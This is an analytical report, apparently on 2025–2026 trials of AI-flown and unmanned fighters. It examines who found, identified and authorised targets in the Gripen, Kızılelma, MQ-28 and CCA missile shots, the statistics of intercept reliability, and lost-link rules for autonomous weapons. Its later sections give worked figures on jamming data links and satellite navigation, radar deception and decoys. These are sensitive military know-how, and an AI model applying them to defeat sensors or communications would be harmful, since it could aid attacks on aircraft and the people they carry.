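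According to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), an airborne radar aircraft gave both Gripens additional targeting data. Saab disabled the command-and-control data in some runs, so Centaur probably relied only on the Gripen's own sensors in those runs. This may have been the most informative part of any of these trials, because the same software faced the same opponent with and without outside data. Saab and Helsing have not published how much the results differed.

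They also have not published how many fights Centaur won. Saab's chief innovation officer, who flew with Centaur, said "it is not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent supported by AI. His opinion is informed, but Saab is one of the companies behind the project.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reported instead that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Saab and Helsing both stated that the Gripen E gave control to Centaur, and they are more likely to be right about their own aircraft. Perhaps the first two flights were real but used a simulated opponent, which would explain part of the disagreement.

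Unlike the X-62A, the Gripen E was a standard fighter. Saab's head of the Gripen business told journalists that Centaur ran within the aircraft's main electronics and communicated with its sensors and flight controls. The trial therefore shows that a learned agent can work with the systems of a fighter already in production. A pilot remained responsible for the shot and for taking over if something went wrong, so the trial does not show that the agent could manage without one.

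### Simulated adversaries in the US Navy's test

In December 2025, the US Navy tested Hivemind on two real BQM-177A target drones against simulated adversaries. A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and assigned the drones patrol positions to defend. When the adversaries moved towards those positions, the drones responded as their tasks required, according to Southern Maryland News Net.

A digital target doesn't require a sensor to pick out a faint echo or see through cloud. Engineers can add errors to the data to make the task more realistic, but only errors they have thought of. The Navy did not describe any onboard sensor detecting or tracking an adversary. Its test is therefore evidence that the drones could receive and carry out orders from a lead aircraft, which an unmanned fighter also has to do, but not that they could acquire targets.

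A Navy programme official called the test the first in which the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". She meant that the operator could not see the drone, not that the drone was fighting a distant enemy.

Simulated adversaries can't collide with the aircraft under test, and engineers can repeat the same attack as often as they like. Live intercepts need a second aircraft, a crew and safe airspace, so trials usually include only a few.

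### What 27 intercepts can prove

Suppose that every intercept has the same probability p of failing, and that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that n intercepts in a row all succeed is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 27 successes, p is 10.5%. An aircraft whose true failure rate was one intercept in ten would still have about a 6% chance of completing 27 in a row.

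The 10.5% is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may well be much lower. Someone who considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test would have an average estimate of 1 in 29, or about 3.4%, after 27 successes.

Under the same formula, it takes 299 flawless trials to show an error rate below 1%. At the HAVE HEAT pace of 27 intercepts in eight flights, this would take about 89 flights. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to 473.

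These figures assume that every attempt succeeded. Lockheed Martin reported 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts but not the number of attempts, which may not be public. If the agent had tried 30 times and failed three, the upper limit would be about 24%. The company also did not define a successful intercept. It might mean reaching a set distance and angle from the T-38, or satisfying the crew.

Intercepts on the same flight were also not fully independent, because they shared the same weather and sensor calibration, and probably the same software version and target pilot. A problem with any of these could have spoiled every intercept on that flight. In the extreme case, where all the intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 31%.

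The truth probably lies somewhere between 8 and 27 observations. A common correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) ρ

where m is the average number of attempts per flight and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. With 27 attempts in eight flights, m is about 3.4. If ρ is 0.5, the 27 intercepts count as roughly 12 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 22%. Nobody outside the programme can calculate ρ without the results of each flight.

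The MQ-20's announced intercept of January 2026 and the Kızılelma's lock are each a single success (n = 1), so the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. One success shows that the aircraft can do the task, which may be all a first demonstration is meant to show, but it gives almost no information about how often the aircraft would fail.

Companies also choose what to announce. If ten companies each tried one intercept and five failed, the public might hear only about the five successes. A long list of successful demonstrations is therefore weaker evidence than a test series whose organisers commit in advance to publishing every result.

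Even 299 successful intercepts of a T-38 without a failure would show reliability only against similar targets in similar conditions. A fighter that turned hard or flew behind cloud might be much harder to intercept. The reliability needed also depends on the consequences of a failure. An unmanned fighter that missed one intercept in ten might still be very useful, since missiles often miss too, but one that attacked one in every hundred airliners it met would be intolerable. None of these trials measured how often such mistakes occur.

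Engineers can learn more from a few flights if they measure errors as well as count successes. If the T-38 recorded its position once a second, a five-minute intercept would give them 300 comparisons between the track and the true position. Successive errors would be correlated, so these would count as fewer than 300 independent measurements, but eight flights could still give a fair estimate of the usual tracking error. Engineers would learn much less about rare failures, such as a lost track. Lockheed Martin described the infrared data as classified, so such measurements will probably stay secret.

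## What happened when unmanned fighters fired missiles?

Four types of unmanned fighter fired radar-guided missiles in publicly announced tests between November 2025 and November 2026. The Kızılelma and the MQ-28 each destroyed a real target drone, while the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A fired at digital targets. A live shot tests things a simulated one can't, such as whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and flies where the aircraft sends it, but it doesn't show that the aircraft found the target itself. In the MQ-28 test at Woomera, another aircraft found the target, and the two American tests had no physical target to find.

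### The Kızılelma off Sinop

The Kızılelma fired first, over the Black Sea off Sinop in northern Türkiye. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) and The Aviationist (2025) date the shot to 28 November. European Security & Defence (2025) and Yaylali's *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (2025) give 29 November, which is perhaps slightly more likely because Yaylali was summarising an announcement by Baykar and the Turkish Ministry of Defence.

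The Kızılelma carried two Gökdoğan missiles, one of them apparently inert. It flew in formation with four Turkish F-16s, while a fifth followed as a safety aircraft and an Akıncı drone filmed the flight. The organisers then launched a fast, jet-powered target drone. According to Baykar's press release, reprinted in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025), the Kızılelma's Murad radar detected and tracked the target, and the aircraft then fired one missile from under its wing.

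The published video shows the missile climbing after launch. Thinner air slows a missile less, so it keeps more of its energy for the end of the flight. A camera on the target recorded an almost head-on collision. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, later wrote that the Kızılelma had launched two missiles in December. This is probably a mistake, because Baykar announced the test on 30 November and the earlier reports describe only one launch.

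At first it was unclear which sensor had acquired the target. TWZ quoted a statement by General Ziya Cemal Kadıoğlu, the air force commander, who credited the Murad radar and the missile but did not explain what the radar had done. TWZ noted that the Toygun electro-optical sensor might have found the target instead, or that the F-16s might have tracked it and sent the track to the Kızılelma by data link. According to Baykar's press release, the Kızılelma's own radar detected and tracked the target. European Security & Defence and Janes report the same, but both may be repeating Baykar's account. The claim is plausible because the same radar had locked on to an F-16 earlier that month.

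Even so, somebody could have told the aircraft which part of the sky to search, since the organisers knew when and where the target would launch. Baykar also did not say which aircraft sent the missile its corrections in flight. The Kızılelma is the most likely, but an F-16 could have done it.

The shot was probably not difficult. A nearly head-on impact suggests the drone was flying towards the missile and did not turn away. Yaylali described the target as beyond visual range, but Baykar's release uses that phrase for the type of missile. None of these accounts gives the distance.

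### The human role in the Turkish shot

None of these accounts identifies who authorised the Turkish shot or when. Baykar's release describes the radar, the missile and the formation in some detail but does not mention the operators. TWZ asked whether pilots in the F-16s, a crew on the ground or both had controlled the unmanned aircraft, but could not find out.

Kadıoğlu and another senior general were aboard the F-16s, along with the heads of Baykar and Aselsan, which made the radar. Baykar wrote that they were "overseeing the historic strike from the cockpits", which probably means that they watched it. TWZ notes that controlling an unmanned jet from a crewed fighter would be a very significant achievement for Türkiye. Baykar promoted the test as an example of crewed and unmanned aircraft operating together, but described only the formation flight. The company would presumably have announced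 it if somebody in an F-16 had directed the shot, so a ground crew more likely did.

Somebody almost certainly gave permission to fire. The missile was live and six friendly aircraft were nearby, one of them carrying the head of the air force, so the organisers are unlikely to have left the decision to software. An operator may have selected the radar track and pressed a button to fire, or may have approved the attack once and left the timing to the aircraft. Either would be semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person had picked the target.

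How the aircraft identified the target is equally unclear. In a post that The Aviationist reproduced, Aselsan's chief executive listed a Turkish IFF system alongside the radar. If the Kızılelma can interrogate other aircraft, it could have interrogated the six friendly aircraft present that day. Nobody has reported whether it did so before firing. It did not need to, because the organisers had launched the target themselves.

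### The MQ-28 at Woomera

The MQ-28's shot took place on 8 December 2025 at Woomera, a test range in South Australia. Its organisers explained who did what far more clearly. Boeing (2025) gives this sequence:

1. The MQ-28, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A took off from separate places. The E-7A is a radar aircraft whose crew can direct other aircraft.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 and supervised the engagement.
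3. The F/A-18F joined the MQ-28 in formation, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
5. The E-7A authorised the attack.
6. The MQ-28 fired an AIM-120, an American radar-guided missile, and destroyed the target.

The published video does not show the impact, as The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) noted. But the Australian Department of Defence (2025) also reported that the MQ-28 had destroyed the target, a jet-powered Phoenix drone. Boeing and the department both have a stake in the programme, but a false claim would be hard to keep up, since the US Air Force and Navy, the missile's manufacturer and others also took part.

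By Boeing's account, the F/A-18F acquired the target and a person on the E-7A permitted the attack. The MQ-28 flew into position and released the missile. Boeing advertised the test as showing "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", but The Aviationist concluded that the MQ-28 had acted as a launcher for the other two aircraft, which seems right. Some early MQ-28s carry an infrared search and track sensor, but neither Boeing nor the Australian Department of Defence says this one detected anything.

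The test is still good evidence that one aircraft can fire a missile using another aircraft's track. Position errors in either aircraft and delays on the data link can make such a track inaccurate, but the missile hit, so the total error must have been small enough for its seeker to find the target, at least in that test. Boeing did not give the distances involved or identify the aircraft that updated the missile after launch.

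The authorisation is the best documented of the four. An operator aboard a particular aircraft gave it for one engagement, after a crewed fighter had identified the target.

### Two shots over the Mojave Desert

The US Air Force's two prototypes fired AIM-120s at digital targets over the Mojave Desert in California. The YFQ-44A fired in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November. Stassis (2026) reported the November shot in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*.

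The Air Force prepared for longer than Türkiye did. The Kızılelma first flew with a Gökdoğan ten days before it fired one. The YFQ-44A was already flying with inert AIM-120s in February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. Engineers used these flights to collect data on how the aircraft handled with a missile attached. They then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and tested in simulation whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

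Trevithick quotes an Anduril vice president's short account of the July shot. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base, and Anduril's Lattice software "ingested a target track". An operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired. The word "ingested" suggests that the track came from outside the aircraft's own sensors, which could not have detected a digital target anyway. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert. This presumably means it had no explosive warhead, since the Air Force also called the test "live-fire".

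General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the shot proved that such aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The same release rules out autonomous use of weapons and reserves every decision to fire for a human operator. The two statements are compatible if White meant the routine work that follows the operator's order, such as preparing the missile, giving it the target's position and releasing it. That would be a modest form of autonomy, and crewed fighters also automate much of this work.

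Much less is public about the November shot. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) is mainly about the internal weapons bay and does not mention the target or the operator. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that the launch followed the same preparatory stages, including the checks on operator commands, so an operator probably ordered this launch too.

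Carrying missiles in an internal bay makes an aircraft harder to detect, because a missile under the wing reflects radar. If an aircraft has a radar cross-section of 0.05 m² and its external missile adds 0.1 m², the total triples, and an enemy radar can detect the aircraft from about 32% farther away, though real reflections do not add up quite so simply. The Kızılelma, the MQ-28 and the YFQ-44A all carried their missiles externally, but TWZ reports that the Kızılelma is also meant to carry weapons internally. Firing from a bay is harder because the doors have to open in a fast airflow and the missile has to drop clear of them. The missile's seeker also can't detect the target before release, so the missile depends entirely on the target track that the aircraft supplies.

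The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to each shot.

| Aircraft and date | Who found the target? | Who identified it? | Who authorised the shot? | Was the target real? | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, 28 or 29 November 2025 | Its own radar, according to Baykar | Not stated, but the organisers had launched it | Not stated | Yes, a jet-powered drone, which the missile hit | Naval News, TWZ |
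| MQ-28, 8 December 2025 | The F/A-18F | The F/A-18F | An operator aboard the E-7A | Yes, a jet-powered drone, which the missile destroyed | Boeing, Australian Department of Defence |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Nobody; the software received a track | Nobody | An operator, who ordered the attack | No, digital | Trevithick, U.S. Air Force |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Nobody; source of the track not stated | Nobody | Probably an operator | No, digital | Stassis, General Atomics |

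Only the Turkish shot tested whether an unmanned fighter could acquire and hit a real target. It is also the shot with the least public information about human control.

### Earlier air-to-air shots by drones

In 2002 the US Air Force fitted heat-seeking Stinger missiles to Predators, which are slow, propeller-driven drones. One of them fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter, which then shot the drone down. Baykar's press release was therefore wrong to claim, more than two decades later, that "no other unmanned platform has achieved air-to-air firing capability to date".

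The Predator's larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, did better in a November 2017 test, destroying a target drone with a heat-seeking missile that TWZ identifies as an AIM-9X Sidewinder. European Security & Defence cited this test to correct Baykar's claim. In October 2024, another MQ-9 apparently fired at an unidentified object off Yemen. A US congressman released a video of the incident in 2025 and said the missile seemed to have had no effect. TWZ believes this was the first known time a Reaper engaged something in the air during real operations.

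Baykar also claimed, more narrowly, that the Kızılelma was the first unmanned fighter jet to destroy a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. This is probably true. European Security & Defence accepts most of it, and TWZ found no evidence that Russia's S-70 had fired any of the air-to-air missiles it reportedly carried in flight. TWZ also cautions, however, that the United States or China may have done similar work in secret.

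The other claims are also correct, mainly because each is narrow. Boeing said that no autonomous aircraft had previously completed an engagement with an AIM-120, which is consistent with the Kızılelma's earlier engagement because it used a Turkish missile. Trevithick called the YFQ-44A the first American CCA to fire an air-to-air missile. General Atomics could still claim the first launch from a CCA's internal bay.

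These firsts are weak evidence of autonomy, because the Predator could fire an air-to-air missile in 2002 with a crew on the ground flying it by remote control. The aircraft and missiles have changed since then. A radar-guided missile can hit from much farther away than a Stinger, and a jet can get into position against faster targets.

The difference between unmanned fighters and other drones has also become less clear. In September 2026, Baykar's Akıncı, a propeller-driven drone, destroyed a high-speed target drone off Sinop with a Sungur, an air defence missile made by the Turkish company Roketsan. According to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye's Akinci drone downs aerial target with Sungur missile*, which relies on information from Baykar, the Akıncı detected the target itself. Baykar had already tested the Kemankeş, a small cruise missile, and the Eren, a loitering munition, from the Akıncı against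 airborne targets.

Military Machine's judgement that the Akıncı cannot engage enemy aircraft therefore needs qualifying. The Akıncı can fire at an airborne target, and both it and the Kızılelma can carry versions of the Murad radar. But it would still struggle to chase or escape a fighter, and its target was a drone that could not fire back. Yeni Şafak's report, like the accounts of the Kızılelma's shot, does not identify who authorised the launch.

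### What a digital target can prove

The Air Force has not described its own setup in detail, but the general method of firing at a digital target is simple. Engineers feed the fighter's computer a false track, which the software treats as real and uses to work out when to fire. The missile receives the same false data and flies towards the predicted meeting point, where there is nothing to hit.

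The most basic goal of a test firing is safe separation, meaning that the missile leaves without striking the aircraft or upsetting its flight. SOFX's *U.S. Air Force Releases First Image of YFQ-44A Fury Armed With AIM-120* (2026) quotes General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, naming it as one of the goals of the programme's weapons testing. A missile that is just dropped falls only about 0.4 metres in its first 0.3 seconds. If the aircraft pushes it down at 5 metres per second, it is almost 2 metres away by then, and its motor can ignite more safely. The MQ-28 pushed its missile down before the motor lit. Releasing a missile also makes the aircraft suddenly lighter, on one side if the missile hung under a wing, and flight control has to correct for this. The airflow around a particular aircraft may differ from what engineers predict, so at some point they have to release a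 real missile.

The shot also tests whether an operator's order reaches the aircraft and launches the right missile with the right target data, and whether the aircraft fires only when ordered. A fault here could be very dangerous, and engineers can look for it just as well with a digital target as with a real one.

Finally, engineers can use the missile's flight to check the computer models that predict it. Suppose a model predicts that the missile will be 40 km away after 45 seconds, but it has flown only 38.5 km. The model has overestimated the distance by almost 4%, and with the same error, a fighter using it to decide when to shoot would overestimate a 54 km reach by about 2 km. The Air Force has plenty of data on AIM-120s from crewed fighters, but an unmanned fighter may launch them at other speeds and heights. White said the YFQ-44A's shot had allowed the programme to check its digital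 models against "actual data".

A digital target leaves detection, tracking and identification untested, as did the simulated adversaries in the US Navy's test. The seeker in the missile's nose also has no target to find at the end of the flight.

A false track may also be unrealistically accurate. The seeker in the earlier example covers about 1.4 km to either side when it switches on. If the track's sideways error at that moment has a standard deviation of 1 km, the target lies outside the search area about 16% of the time. A digital target whose track has no error is always inside it. To add realistic errors, engineers first have to measure real ones in tests with real sensors and aircraft.

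A test of only part of an engagement can make the whole system seem more reliable than it is. Suppose an engagement has six links that each work 95% of the time, independently of one another. All six work together about 74% of the time. A test of only three links succeeds about 86% of the time, and its results provide no information about the other three.

A digital target was still a reasonable choice for the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A. Crewed fighters have used the AIM-120 for decades, and its seeker and warhead are not new. The shots tested the aircraft, the launch equipment and the link to the operator, which were new. A digital target can also fly paths that a target drone could not follow. But the shots left out the unmanned fighters' sensors and tracking software, which are also new, at least in this combination.

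Crewed fighters' first shots can also stop short of a complete engagement. In January 2022 an F-15EX fired its first missile, an AIM-120D, over the Gulf of Mexico. Its crew found a real target drone with the jet's own sensors and tracked it before firing. The Air Force followed the missile for part of its flight, judged the test a success and ended the flight early, without a hit, according to Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022). The project manager called this "an end-to-end verification of the entire weapons system". Anduril also described the YFQ-44A's shot as "end-to-end", although it began with a supplied track, whereas the F-15EX's test included target acquisition.

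A sensible next step for the American aircraft would be to repeat the F-15EX test with a real target drone and a track from the aircraft's own sensors. The missile would not have to destroy the drone.

### What auditors and the Pentagon's test office have said

The two official bodies best placed to judge the American shots published their latest annual reports too early to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* on 2 July 2026, shortly before the YFQ-44A fired. The report also does not assess the CCA programme individually.

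GAO's general findings are still relevant. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route for prototypes and early production between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. GAO also reported that few programmes had tested a complete physical prototype in operational conditions while it was connected to a digital model of the system. It recommended that programmes intended for quick delivery either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Department of Defense agreed.

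The Air Force ordered production versions of both CCA designs in June 2026, a month before either prototype had fired a missile, so the order can't have rested on the results of live shots. This may have been a sensible risk, since launch equipment and software can change during production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that a congressional committee praised both companies for reaching successful flight demonstrations within 18 months and supported a rapid move to production. The committee was praising speed, which is little evidence of whether the aircraft can find and hit a target.

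White overstated the value of the YFQ-44A's shot when he said in the Air Force's release that it provided "operational validation". The same release describes the shot as part of developmental testing, in which engineers find out whether a system works as designed. A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assesses whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions.

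DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, before any of the four shots. It says the armed forces cannot test every combat situation live and need simulation to fill the gaps. But it also says testers must keep checking the simulations by statistically comparing their predictions with the results of physical tests. The Mojave shots provided such results for the missile's launch and flight, but not for detection and tracking.

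DOT&E has also pointed to gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-range attacks in which several networked systems work together, and has called for better open-air ranges. The MQ-28's shot at Woomera was a small example of such an attack, with three aircraft and one target. Larger tests would need more airspace, more targets and a mock enemy to interfere with the network.

The most useful precedent may be a dispute over the MQ-25, an unmanned tanker that Boeing developed for the US Navy's carriers. The Navy proposed to base a production milestone partly on flights by a prototype that Boeing owned and operated. DOT&E judged this evidence inadequate because the prototype differed from the later design in its structure, fuel system, communications and network architecture. Boeing had also flown the prototype from its own ground station, while the fleet was to use one made by Lockheed Martin.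 The same objection could apply to the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. If the production aircraft have different radios, mission software or control stations, testers will have to repeat at least the parts of the missile shots that depend on them.

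## What changes when communications are jammed and sensors deceived?

The published accounts of the trials so far describe no jamming. Saab came closest to a hostile test when it cut off outside targeting data in some of the Gripen E's runs. In a war, an enemy would try to jam or locate the data link, block satellite navigation, jam the radar and present false targets, probably all at once. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals that look genuine) among the causes of weapon failure, so American designers have to plan for them. All of these attacks have countermeasures, but some of the best need a working data link.

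### Jamming and locating the data link

A jammer drowns out a radio message by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. If the antennas are identical, the ratio of jamming to message at the fighter's receiver is

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

Pⱼ and Pₛ are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the sender, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the fighter. If a ground station and a jammer are both 200 km away, the jammer needs the same power as the station to match the station's signal. If the sender is instead a crewed jet 20 km away and the jammer is still 200 km away, the jammer needs 100 times the jet's power.

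A directional antenna also helps. If it is 100 times as sensitive towards the crewed jet as towards the jammer, the jammer needs 10,000 times the sender's power, although it can make up part of this by focusing its own beam. But the antenna has to keep pointing at the crewed jet while both aircraft turn, and it doesn't help if the jammer is in the same direction. Radios can also hop between channels in a secret order, which forces the jammer to spread its power over all of them. This uses more of the radio spectrum and requires closely synchronised clocks.

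Distant radio jamming does not affect laser links, as Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* points out. However, cloud blocks the links, and a beam 20 metres wide after 20 km has to stay on a manoeuvring jet.

A link can also withstand more jamming if it carries less data. Live video might take 2 million bits a second, while an order to attack, with a track number, a time limit and a code that proves who sent it, might fit into 200 bits. A radio that takes a whole second to send those 200 bits puts 10,000 times as much energy into each one as it does with video, so the order can get through roughly 10,000 times as much jamming. However, an operator on such a link sees only a few numbers and no picture.

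Encryption and authentication codes make it very hard for an enemy to forge an order, but they do not stop jamming.

The fighter also gives away its position whenever it transmits, because two enemy receivers can each measure the signal's direction and locate the fighter where the two lines cross. To reduce this risk, it can reply in short, weak bursts or listen without replying. A silent fighter can still receive an order to attack or to stop, but the operator doesn't get its tracks and can't confirm that the order arrived.

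### Denying satellite navigation

Signals from navigation satellites, which orbit about 20,000 km up, are extremely faint when they reach the fighter. A one-watt jammer 100 km away, with a clear line of sight, delivers roughly 200 times as much power to the fighter's receiver. The receiver may still detect the satellite signal because its pattern is known in advance, but a 100-watt jammer delivers about 20,000 times the satellite signal's power, too much for an unprotected receiver. A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals and can shift the calculated position away from the true one so gradually that nothing seems wrong.

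The usual fallback is inertial navigation, in which accelerometers and gyroscopes measure every movement since the last known position. It emits nothing and a radio jammer can't affect it, but small errors add up. A good aircraft system drifts by about 1.8 km an hour, so its position estimate may be 900 metres off after half an hour. Visual navigation corrects the drift by matching camera images of the ground to a stored map, but it doesn't work over open sea or above cloud.

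A fighter that attacks with its own radar hardly needs to know where it is, because the radar measures the target's position relative to the fighter. The 900-metre position error matters much more if the track comes from another aircraft, because it shifts the target's apparent position by the same amount. That is more than half of the 1.4 km that the missile's seeker covered to either side in the earlier example.

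Navigation errors also matter if the fighter has permission to attack only within a certain area. If a spoofer shifts the fighter's calculated position by 20 km, the area where it will actually attack shifts by 20 km too. The software can detect a sudden jump by comparing the satellite position with the inertial one, but a shift that looks like ordinary drift is harder to detect.

### Jamming the radar and creating false targets

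A jet that jams a radar has an advantage because the jamming travels only one way, while the radar's signal must travel to the jet and back. Halving the distance between them makes the echo 16 times as strong and the jamming 4 times as strong, so the echo becomes 4 times stronger relative to the jamming. The distance at which the echo becomes strong enough for the radar to pick out is called the burn-through range. If that range is 20 km, a jammer with four times the power reduces it to 10 km.

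Jamming also makes stealth more effective. Without jamming, a 99% smaller radar cross-section cuts detection range by about 68%. Against a target that is jamming, burn-through range depends on the square root of the cross-section instead of the fourth root, so the same reduction cuts that range by 90%, from 20 km to 2 km.

But the fighter can measure the direction of the jammer's signal, and two fighters can combine their measurements to locate the jammer. The fighter can also switch to infrared, as the X-62A did when it stayed "electronically silent" in its HAVE HEAT intercepts, although infrared doesn't give distance directly and fails in cloud.

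Other jammers record the radar's pulse and send it back late. A delay of 20 microseconds adds a false target 3 km behind the real one. If the jammer starts with no delay and slowly increases it, the tracking software may follow the stronger false echo instead of the real jet.

A radar can make it harder for a jammer to deceive it with delayed copies of its pulses by changing frequency from pulse to pulse, so that a late copy no longer matches. But Doppler measurement compares successive pulses at the same frequency, so a radar that keeps changing frequency loses much of its ability to pick out a low-flying jet against the ground.

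Two aircraft can expose many false echoes by comparing radar measurements. Suppose two fighters 20 km apart face a jammer 60 km ahead, and each receives a false echo that appears 3 km behind the jammer. The false echoes lie along different lines of sight, so they appear about a kilometre apart, while a real aircraft would appear in the same place to both fighters. The comparison needs a data link, which the enemy is probably also jamming. It also takes time, and software that waits for confirmation from a second aircraft will miss some real targets.

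A flying decoy passes this test because it is a real object in one place. If four jets approach among 12 decoys and a fighter with two missiles can't tell them apart, there is a 55% chance that it fires both at decoys. If its software recognises 90% of the jets and mistakes 20% of the decoys for jets, the chance drops to roughly 12%. But the fighter may have to fly closer or watch for longer to tell them apart, which gives the real jets time to shoot.

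### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest public test of unmanned aircraft under jamming, though most of them are small and slow. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most crash or drift off course. Both sides have responded by making drones partly autonomous. Navigation aids and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine, and they can guide a drone through the last part of an attack after a person has picked the target. Some drones trail an optical fibre instead of using radio.

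The evidence that jamming has led to full autonomy is weaker. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more specific and probably more reliable. It also fits better with CSIS's estimate that three to six people work on a typical strike with one small drone.

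Fast jets would face the same jamming of their links, but Ukraine is a poor guide to how well they would cope. Most small attack drones need continuous video because the pilot steers by it, while an unmanned fighter flies itself and needs only short messages. A jet also has more space and electrical power for good antennas and inertial sensors, and it can fly close to a crewed aircraft that relays orders. However, it flies high, so jammers hundreds of kilometres away have a direct line of sight to it.

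The kind of autonomy that has spread in Ukraine is also less new in air combat. A drone that homes in on a tank that a person has chosen works much like a missile with its own seeker, which fighters have carried for decades. Recognising a tank on camera at short range is very different from working out which side a jet 60 km away belongs to.

### When the link fails before launch

Suppose an unmanned fighter is closing in on a jet 60 km away. Its operator has examined the track, judged the jet hostile and approved the attack. The operator's link to the aircraft fails 30 seconds before the planned launch.

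A fighter that loses its link may not be able to identify the cause. If the link ran to a ground station, the Earth's curvature could be blocking it. A fighter at 1,000 metres can reach a ground antenna up to about 130 km away, and one at 10,000 metres about 410 km. Climbing might therefore restore the link, but it also exposes the fighter to more enemy radars. If the fighter can't restore the link, it has four main options.

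Returning home is the most familiar response to a lost link, and many remotely controlled aircraft already have routines for it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*. It protects bystanders and saves the aircraft, but if the fighter always goes home, the enemy can defeat it just by jamming it. Friendly air defences may also mistake the returning jet for an attacker, because it is heading for their airfield and not answering the radio. Even in peacetime, manufacturers and operators have used different lost-link procedures, which makes the aircraft less predictable for air traffic controllers, as George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes.

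The fighter could instead hold, circling at an agreed point, ideally outside the jamming, until the link returns. This keeps it available but uses fuel and time. If the holding point is 50 km away, flying there and back at 250 metres per second takes almost seven minutes, and the target will probably have moved by then.

Continuing to observe is often better. The fighter could keep tracking the target from about 80 km away, beyond the 69 km from which an identical enemy missile could reach it in the earlier example. If the link came back for even a second or two, the operator could receive a fresh track and renew or cancel the approval. But the target could attack somebody else in the meantime, and the fighter could come within range of other enemy aircraft or ground-based missiles.

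The last option is to fire under the authorisation the operator has already given. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the operator approved.

### If the operator approved one target

If the approval was for this particular jet, a person has already chosen the target, and the software controls only the launch. Under US policy, the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

However, the operator can no longer cancel an approval if new information shows that the jet is friendly or if a ceasefire begins. If operators cancel 1% of approvals for every minute that passes, the chance that the operator would have cancelled before launch is 0.5% over 30 seconds and 18% over 20 minutes. An approval should therefore expire, probably after a minute or two in a fast-moving fight.

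A missile launched from 60 km flies for most of a minute before it hits, and the operator may be unable to recall it. Anyone who approves a long-range shot already accepts that the situation may change during that time. Firing 30 seconds after the link fails extends this period by about half.

The fighter must also confirm that it is still tracking the same jet. If jamming breaks the track and the radar later detects an aircraft nearby, the software might treat it as the original target. The software would then be choosing a target itself, using evidence the operator never saw. A sensible rule would allow the shot only if the track has been continuous since the approval, the approval has not expired, and no new evidence, such as a friendly IFF reply, contradicts it. Otherwise the fighter should first observe, then hold, and finally return to base.

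The link from the fighter to its missile can also fail. When that is likely, the software should wait for a closer shot, which needs fewer corrections in flight.

### If the operator approved an area and a time

If the operator instead approved attacks on any hostile aircraft within a 40 km square over the next 20 minutes, the fighter keeps that permission when it loses the link. It may attack the jet it was tracking or a different one that arrives later, and it goes home when the time runs out.

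Such limits restrict a fighter less than they appear to. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second can enter the square before the 20 minutes are up if it is within 300 km when the operator gives approval. The operator may therefore have approved attacks on aircraft that nobody has detected yet. No person has selected those aircraft, so US policy would class the weapon as autonomous.

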